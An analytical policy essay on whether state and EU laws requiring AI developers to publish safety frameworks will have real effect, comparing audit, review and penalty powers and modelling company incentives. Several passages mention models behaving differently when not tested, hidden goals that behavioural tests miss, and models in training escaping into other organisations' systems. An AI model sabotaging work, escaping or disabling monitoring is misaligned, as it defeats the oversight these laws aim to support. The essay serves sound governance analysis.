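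2. The causes were structural, so they affect companies as well as public agencies.
3. The AI laws repeat that structure.
4. Nothing particular to AI offsets it.

If all four premises hold, most of the frameworks these laws require will have little effect on what developers do. Each premise is partly true, and the exceptions suggest where frameworks are most likely to have some effect.

### Did plans without a powerful reader usually become rituals?

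The banks' living wills, Florida's land-use plans after 1985 and California's recent housing plans were each read by someone who could penalize the author for a bad plan. They changed more decisions than federal strategic plans before 2010 and California's older housing plans, which had no such reader and changed few.

The pollution-prevention plans of the 1990s are the clearest exception. They seem to have reduced pollution even without a powerful reader, because following them often saved companies money. The premise should therefore be that plans often become rituals when following them burdens the organization that wrote them.

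Some AI precautions serve the developer's own interests. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses something that was very expensive to make, so it has good reason to follow the security section of its framework even if no official reads it. The developer gains much less from holding back a popular model while staff repeat a biology test.

A more general objection is that scholars prefer to study failures, since a plan that works rarely leads to a book or a public inquiry. Suppose governments require 100 plans, and 30 become rituals. If researchers study 20 of the rituals and only five of the other 70 plans, 80 percent of the plans they study will be rituals.

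This objection weakens the evidence from the Nimrod and the Gulf of Mexico, which people investigated because of disasters. It matters much less for studies that didn't start from a failure. Congress's auditors surveyed random samples of managers at the largest federal agencies, and Bennear followed about 31,000 factories. The objection also doesn't easily explain why Californian cities promised far more rezoning once the state could punish them for a bad plan. The evidence that a powerful reader helps is therefore better than the evidence of how often plans fail without one, so it is safer to say that such plans often fail than that they usually do.

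### Do the same causes affect companies?

Public officials wrote vague plans partly because critics could hold precise promises against them, and partly because reviewers found it easier to check headings than to judge the content. A company's lawyers have the same reason to avoid precise promises, and more so if a lawsuit could cost billions. Oil companies' spill plans for the Gulf were as empty as any government department's plans.

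Congress's lack of interest in its agencies' plans has no exact equivalent for AI frameworks. An AI developer's business customers, insurers and investors could lose money if a model caused a disaster, so they may have more reason than a congressional committee to ask what a framework means. But none of them has to approve the framework, and investors would also lose money if a release were delayed.

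Coglianese and Crum treat AI developers as broadly comparable to other regulated companies. They compare management-based regulation of AI to a dog leash, which lets the dog explore but protects other people only if someone holds it firmly. By this analogy, a law that required companies to write their own plans but left nobody to supervise them would not protect the public.

### Who can read, reject or audit a framework?

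The table compares the powers that the AI laws give to people outside the company.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to read the framework | No agency | No agency, but a new office can make rules | A private auditor, from 2028 | The AI Office receives it in full |
| Who can reject it | A court, if the attorney general sues | Same | Same | The Commission can order changes, without approving frameworks in advance |
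| Who audits compliance | Nobody | Nobody | An independent auditor, every year | The company assesses itself; outsiders evaluate models, with exceptions |
| What can follow a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; limits on selling the model |

California's law is the closest to the weak planning laws of the past. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services must review reports of critical safety incidents, but no agency has to read the frameworks. The act doesn't let the office set standards for the frameworks either. It authorises the office to make rules only to let companies report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead. If a framework is too vague, the attorney general has to persuade a court that it isn't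 a "compliant" document.

Legislators had considered a stronger version of the act, with independent audits starting in 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million. The final amendments removed both, according to a legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). Business groups still objected that $1 million was too much for a "possible paperwork error", and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. Both points would be reasonable if a company had left its web address out of a transparency report. But a company can't correct a decision to release an untested model once people have used it to do harm, and the act already makes the fine depend on how severe the violation is.

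New York's law could become much stronger than California's. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a dedicated office funded by developer fees will enforce the law, issue rules and publish a yearly report. If the office makes rules on how much detail a framework needs, the attorney general would have a much better chance of winning a lawsuit against a company whose framework is vague.

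From January 2027, a large developer also can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the items the act lists are the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The New York State Senate's amended text also requires the statement to contain any information the office asks for. An ambitious office might use that wording to ask about safety, and a company might challenge the request in court. But the office could also comply with the act by collecting only the listed details and never reading a framework.

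Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires someone outside the company to check whether it followed its framework. The company and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but it can forbid copying and restrict note-taking. Illinois also requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, which a diligent auditor might test by asking when the head of safety last stopped a release.

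The audit depends heavily on the framework's wording, however. If a developer has promised to apply "appropriate mitigations", an auditor will probably find that it did. The auditor has to check whether the developer complied with its framework, but not whether its safety thresholds are sensible. The developer also chooses the auditor, so it could replace a strict one the following year. It must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but both the published version and the copy it sends to the state have redactions.

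Finding good auditors will be hard. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that an opponent of the bill complained in committee that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then added requirements for auditors, but a representative of the trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would make subjective judgements without national standards or certification. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. In these conditions, auditors could easily check that a procedure exists instead of whether it works, as Power described in *The Audit Society*.

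Even so, the audits could make a difference. An audit that finds problems could give the attorney general evidence of a broken promise that no outsider would otherwise have found, though a bad result isn't a violation in itself. A company that knows an auditor is coming may also keep better records of its decisions.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can inspect and fine companies, and under Article 93 of the AI Act it can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company would care far more about losing the European market than about a $1 million fine. Companies don't need the Commission to approve a framework before they release a model, but it can act against a company whose framework is inadequate, so it is the nearest equivalent to the American regulators who rejected the banks' living wills. Those regulators took years to impose a penalty, and the Commission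 has had its full powers for only four months.

The EU code also requires outside evaluations of models, but CSIS points out that a company can skip them if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception means the shortage of experts could weaken the European rules as well as the audits in Illinois. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while industry argued that the requirement went further than the AI Act.

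California's law therefore follows the old structure most clearly, and it is the only one of the three state laws in force. The New York and Illinois laws add some of the features it lacks, and the EU's rules have most of them.

### What is different about AI developers?

The laws apply to very few companies. Florida's planning department once had to review about 12,000 plan changes in a year, but one analyst could read every Californian framework in a few weeks. Legislative staff expected the act to cost the Office of Emergency Services perhaps a few million dollars a year, so the office should be able to afford that analyst. It also employs at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write Carnegie's November report on SB 53 (Ziosi and others). So the main obstacle is that the law doesn't tell the office to read the frameworks.

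Unpaid readers have partly filled the gap. The Midas Project based its accusations against OpenAI on a comparison of the company's frameworks with its published reports. Such criticism embarrasses a company in front of customers and recruits, but a nonprofit can't force the company to hand over its files.

Employees can see much more, and many people who work on AI safety chose the job because they worry about the technology, which was probably not true of the contractor who wrote the Gulf oil-spill plans. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general about a violation of the act, including a failure to follow the framework. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report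 concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports with officers and directors every quarter.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for these protections. Contractors no longer qualify, and the act's own protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who discovers a breach has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's legislators removed such protections from the RAISE Act altogether, according to CSIS. Even good protections are less useful when frameworks are vague, because an employee can't easily report a breach of "appropriate mitigations".

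The best reason to doubt the prediction is that the leading developers wrote frameworks before any law required them, whereas agencies mostly began strategic planning because Congress told them to. OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra because of a threshold in a policy it had adopted voluntarily, so at least one developer had a plan with some substance when SB 53 took effect.

Anthropic argued in its letter supporting SB 53 that the law would protect such practices, and that without it competition could give developers "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes. The law may have helped to keep companies publishing, but less than two months after it took effect, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its own voluntary policy. Companies can weaken their legally required frameworks too, so SB 53 gives them little assurance that their competitors will keep to the same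 standard.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements should cover blog posts and voluntary policies as well as the frameworks. This gives companies a reason not to advertise protections they don't have, but they can also avoid the risk of violating the ban by saying less.

Other features of AI make rituals more likely, starting with how quickly companies release models. The law requires a company to review its framework once a year, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between February and September 2026. An annual auditor might spend weeks reviewing the decision to release a model that customers had stopped using.

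Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. Under SB 53, even officials at the Office of Emergency Services can read summaries of internal risks only if they have a specific need to know. The trade groups that opposed the bill reasonably warned that criminals or foreign governments could use such details, but secrecy also keeps the details from people who might notice that a framework isn't working.

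Even an outsider with full access to a company's test results might not be able to tell whether a model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* why tests of a model's behaviour can't prove that it has no hidden goals. Suppose one model would never sabotage its developer's work, and another would do so only when it detected no signs of testing. Both could give identical answers and pass every test. Housing plans are easier to check, because an inspector can visit the plot in a few years and see whether anyone has built on it.

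Seth and Sankarapu compared what 21 laws and other policies seem to require evaluators to verify with the access that evaluators usually had in 2024 and 2025. Of the seven cases they discuss in most detail, only SB 53 fell entirely into their worst category. That rating seems harsh, because SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages risk, not to prove that a model has no hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu accept that ordinary tests are often enough to answer narrower questions, such as whether a model can do a particular task.

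A model's internal activity may provide better evidence. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which simple detectors trained on that activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But outside evaluators generally lacked the access needed to run such detectors. Until they have it, a regulator will depend on the company for the most important evidence about loss of control.

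On balance, AI developers differ from the organizations that wrote older mandated plans, but the most helpful differences mainly protect the developers' voluntary policies. Committed staff and habits that began before the law can keep a company using its voluntary policy, but they do much less to encourage it to put its real commitments into the document that the attorney general can enforce.

### How a small fine can encourage vague promises

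SB 53 makes a company's framework legally binding, which gives the company a reason to promise less. A simplified example shows how this works and why a larger fine alone wouldn't solve the problem.

Suppose a company has $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which SB 53 requires a framework. It is deciding whether to promise that outside testers will have two weeks with each new model before release. It expects that in one year out of five it will be in a hurry, and will have to either break the promise or delay a model by two weeks. The model would earn $50 million a year, so the delay would cost about $1.9 million. If the company breaks its promise, there is a 50 percent chance that the attorney general will find out and win the maximum penalty. The expected penalty is therefore:

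0.5 × $1 million = $500,000

This is less than $1.9 million, so the company would save money by breaking its promise. Even if the state were certain to catch it, the maximum fine would equal less than 18 hours of its revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the fine would equal 26 minutes of revenue.

The fine still affects what the company writes. Because it expects to break the promise in one year out of five, the expected cost of making the promise is:

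0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million = $100,000 a year

If the company instead promises "appropriate outside testing", it can expect to pay almost nothing, because the state could hardly ever prove a breach. Ten precise promises like the first one would cost it about $1 million a year. The fine therefore gives the company a reason to avoid precise promises, even though it is too small to make the company keep them.

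If the maximum fine were $100 million, the expected penalty for a breach would be $50 million, so the company would keep its promise and accept the delay. Delays would occur in one year out of five and cost about $380,000 a year on average, so the company would still save money by writing the vague version.

Now suppose a reviewer can reject a vague framework and hold up a model until the company improves it. If vague wording carries a 50 percent chance each year of a month's delay, it costs the company about $2.1 million a year. A precise promise is now much cheaper. Whether the company keeps it depends on the fine:

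| | Nobody can reject a vague framework | A reviewer can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine of $1 million | The company writes vaguely | It writes precisely, but breaks the promise when in a hurry |
| Maximum fine of $100 million | The company writes vaguely | It writes precisely and keeps the promise |

California is in the top left of the table, although a vague document carries some risk there because companies must publish a "compliant" one. Much like the larger fine, lawsuits after an accident would give a company a reason to keep its existing promises, but a stronger reason to avoid making new ones.

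Real companies don't decide everything this way. A precise promise can win over cautious customers, attract researchers who care about safety, and help in court if the company can show that it followed a demanding procedure. xAI put numerical limits in its legally required framework, which this example would not predict. But the example fits Anthropic and OpenAI, which have kept separate voluntary policies that California's attorney general can't directly enforce.

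### Would OpenAI's amendments to SB 53 help?

In August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, like the two that broke into Hugging Face. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, so the gap in the law affected more than one company.

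These changes would fix a real weakness. They could lead developers to discover dangerous behaviour before release, and if the state also required developers to report it, officials would have evidence to compare with the companies' frameworks. But the definition follows the July incident so closely that it would exclude a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems. SB 53's existing category for deception might cover that case, however.

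The proposals, as Constantin describes them, don't include an independent audit, a larger fine or a reviewer who could reject a framework, so California would stay in the top left of the example's table. OpenAI had tightened its own monitoring that month, so it would probably find the new duty easier to meet than a competitor that hadn't. Each developer can accept the burden more easily when all of them must follow the rule, so this advantage doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

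The Carnegie report also treats SB 53 as a first step. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. But evaluators who are both expert and independent are hard to find. Of the people who worked on the report, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI, besides the one who joined the state's emergency office.

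### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators have begun working inside the developers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

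Letting evaluators talk to engineers and read internal documents would be a bigger change than anything SB 53 requires. Evaluators could then discover whether staff use the framework when deciding on a release. Such access might also let outsiders examine a model's internal activity, which Seth and Sankarapu said outsiders usually couldn't do.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for regulators who can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings or end the arrangement, which the company can also end. The evaluators' influence therefore depends on how much the company fears a bad report and whether sending them away would make it look worse.

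Better detection could even make legal frameworks vaguer. In the example, suppose embedded evaluators raise the chance that the state can prove a breach from 50 to 90 percent. The expected fine rises to $900,000, which is still less than the $1.9 million cost of a delay, so the company still breaks its promise. But making the promise now costs the company $180,000 a year instead of $100,000, which gives it more reason to be vague. Evaluators can counter this by criticising vague wording as well as broken promises. If METR reported that it couldn't tell what a framework committed a company to do, customers and regulators would have reason to ask why.

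### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, could bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois does. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

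The auditors will therefore probably arrive a month before the standards. This may not matter, since an audit takes time to plan, but until the standards exist, an auditor can do little more than compare what a company does with what its own documents say. If the standards require only a safety team, a policy and a process for approving releases, every signatory could pass without changing a decision. The standards would be more useful if they required auditors to trace several recent releases from the test results to the final approval, and to interview anyone who had objected.

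The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would not automatically face a fine, but the federal government can pressure developers in other ways. In June it used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, according to CSIS. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may take a voluntary commitment seriously. But officials who can decide case by case whom to punish may pay more attention to a company's politics than to its safety record, and a later president could drop the accord.

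Illinois law gives companies a more lasting reason to want thorough federal audits. It lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's. If the federal audits are weaker, companies will also need a state audit from 2028, unless Congress overrides the Illinois law first.
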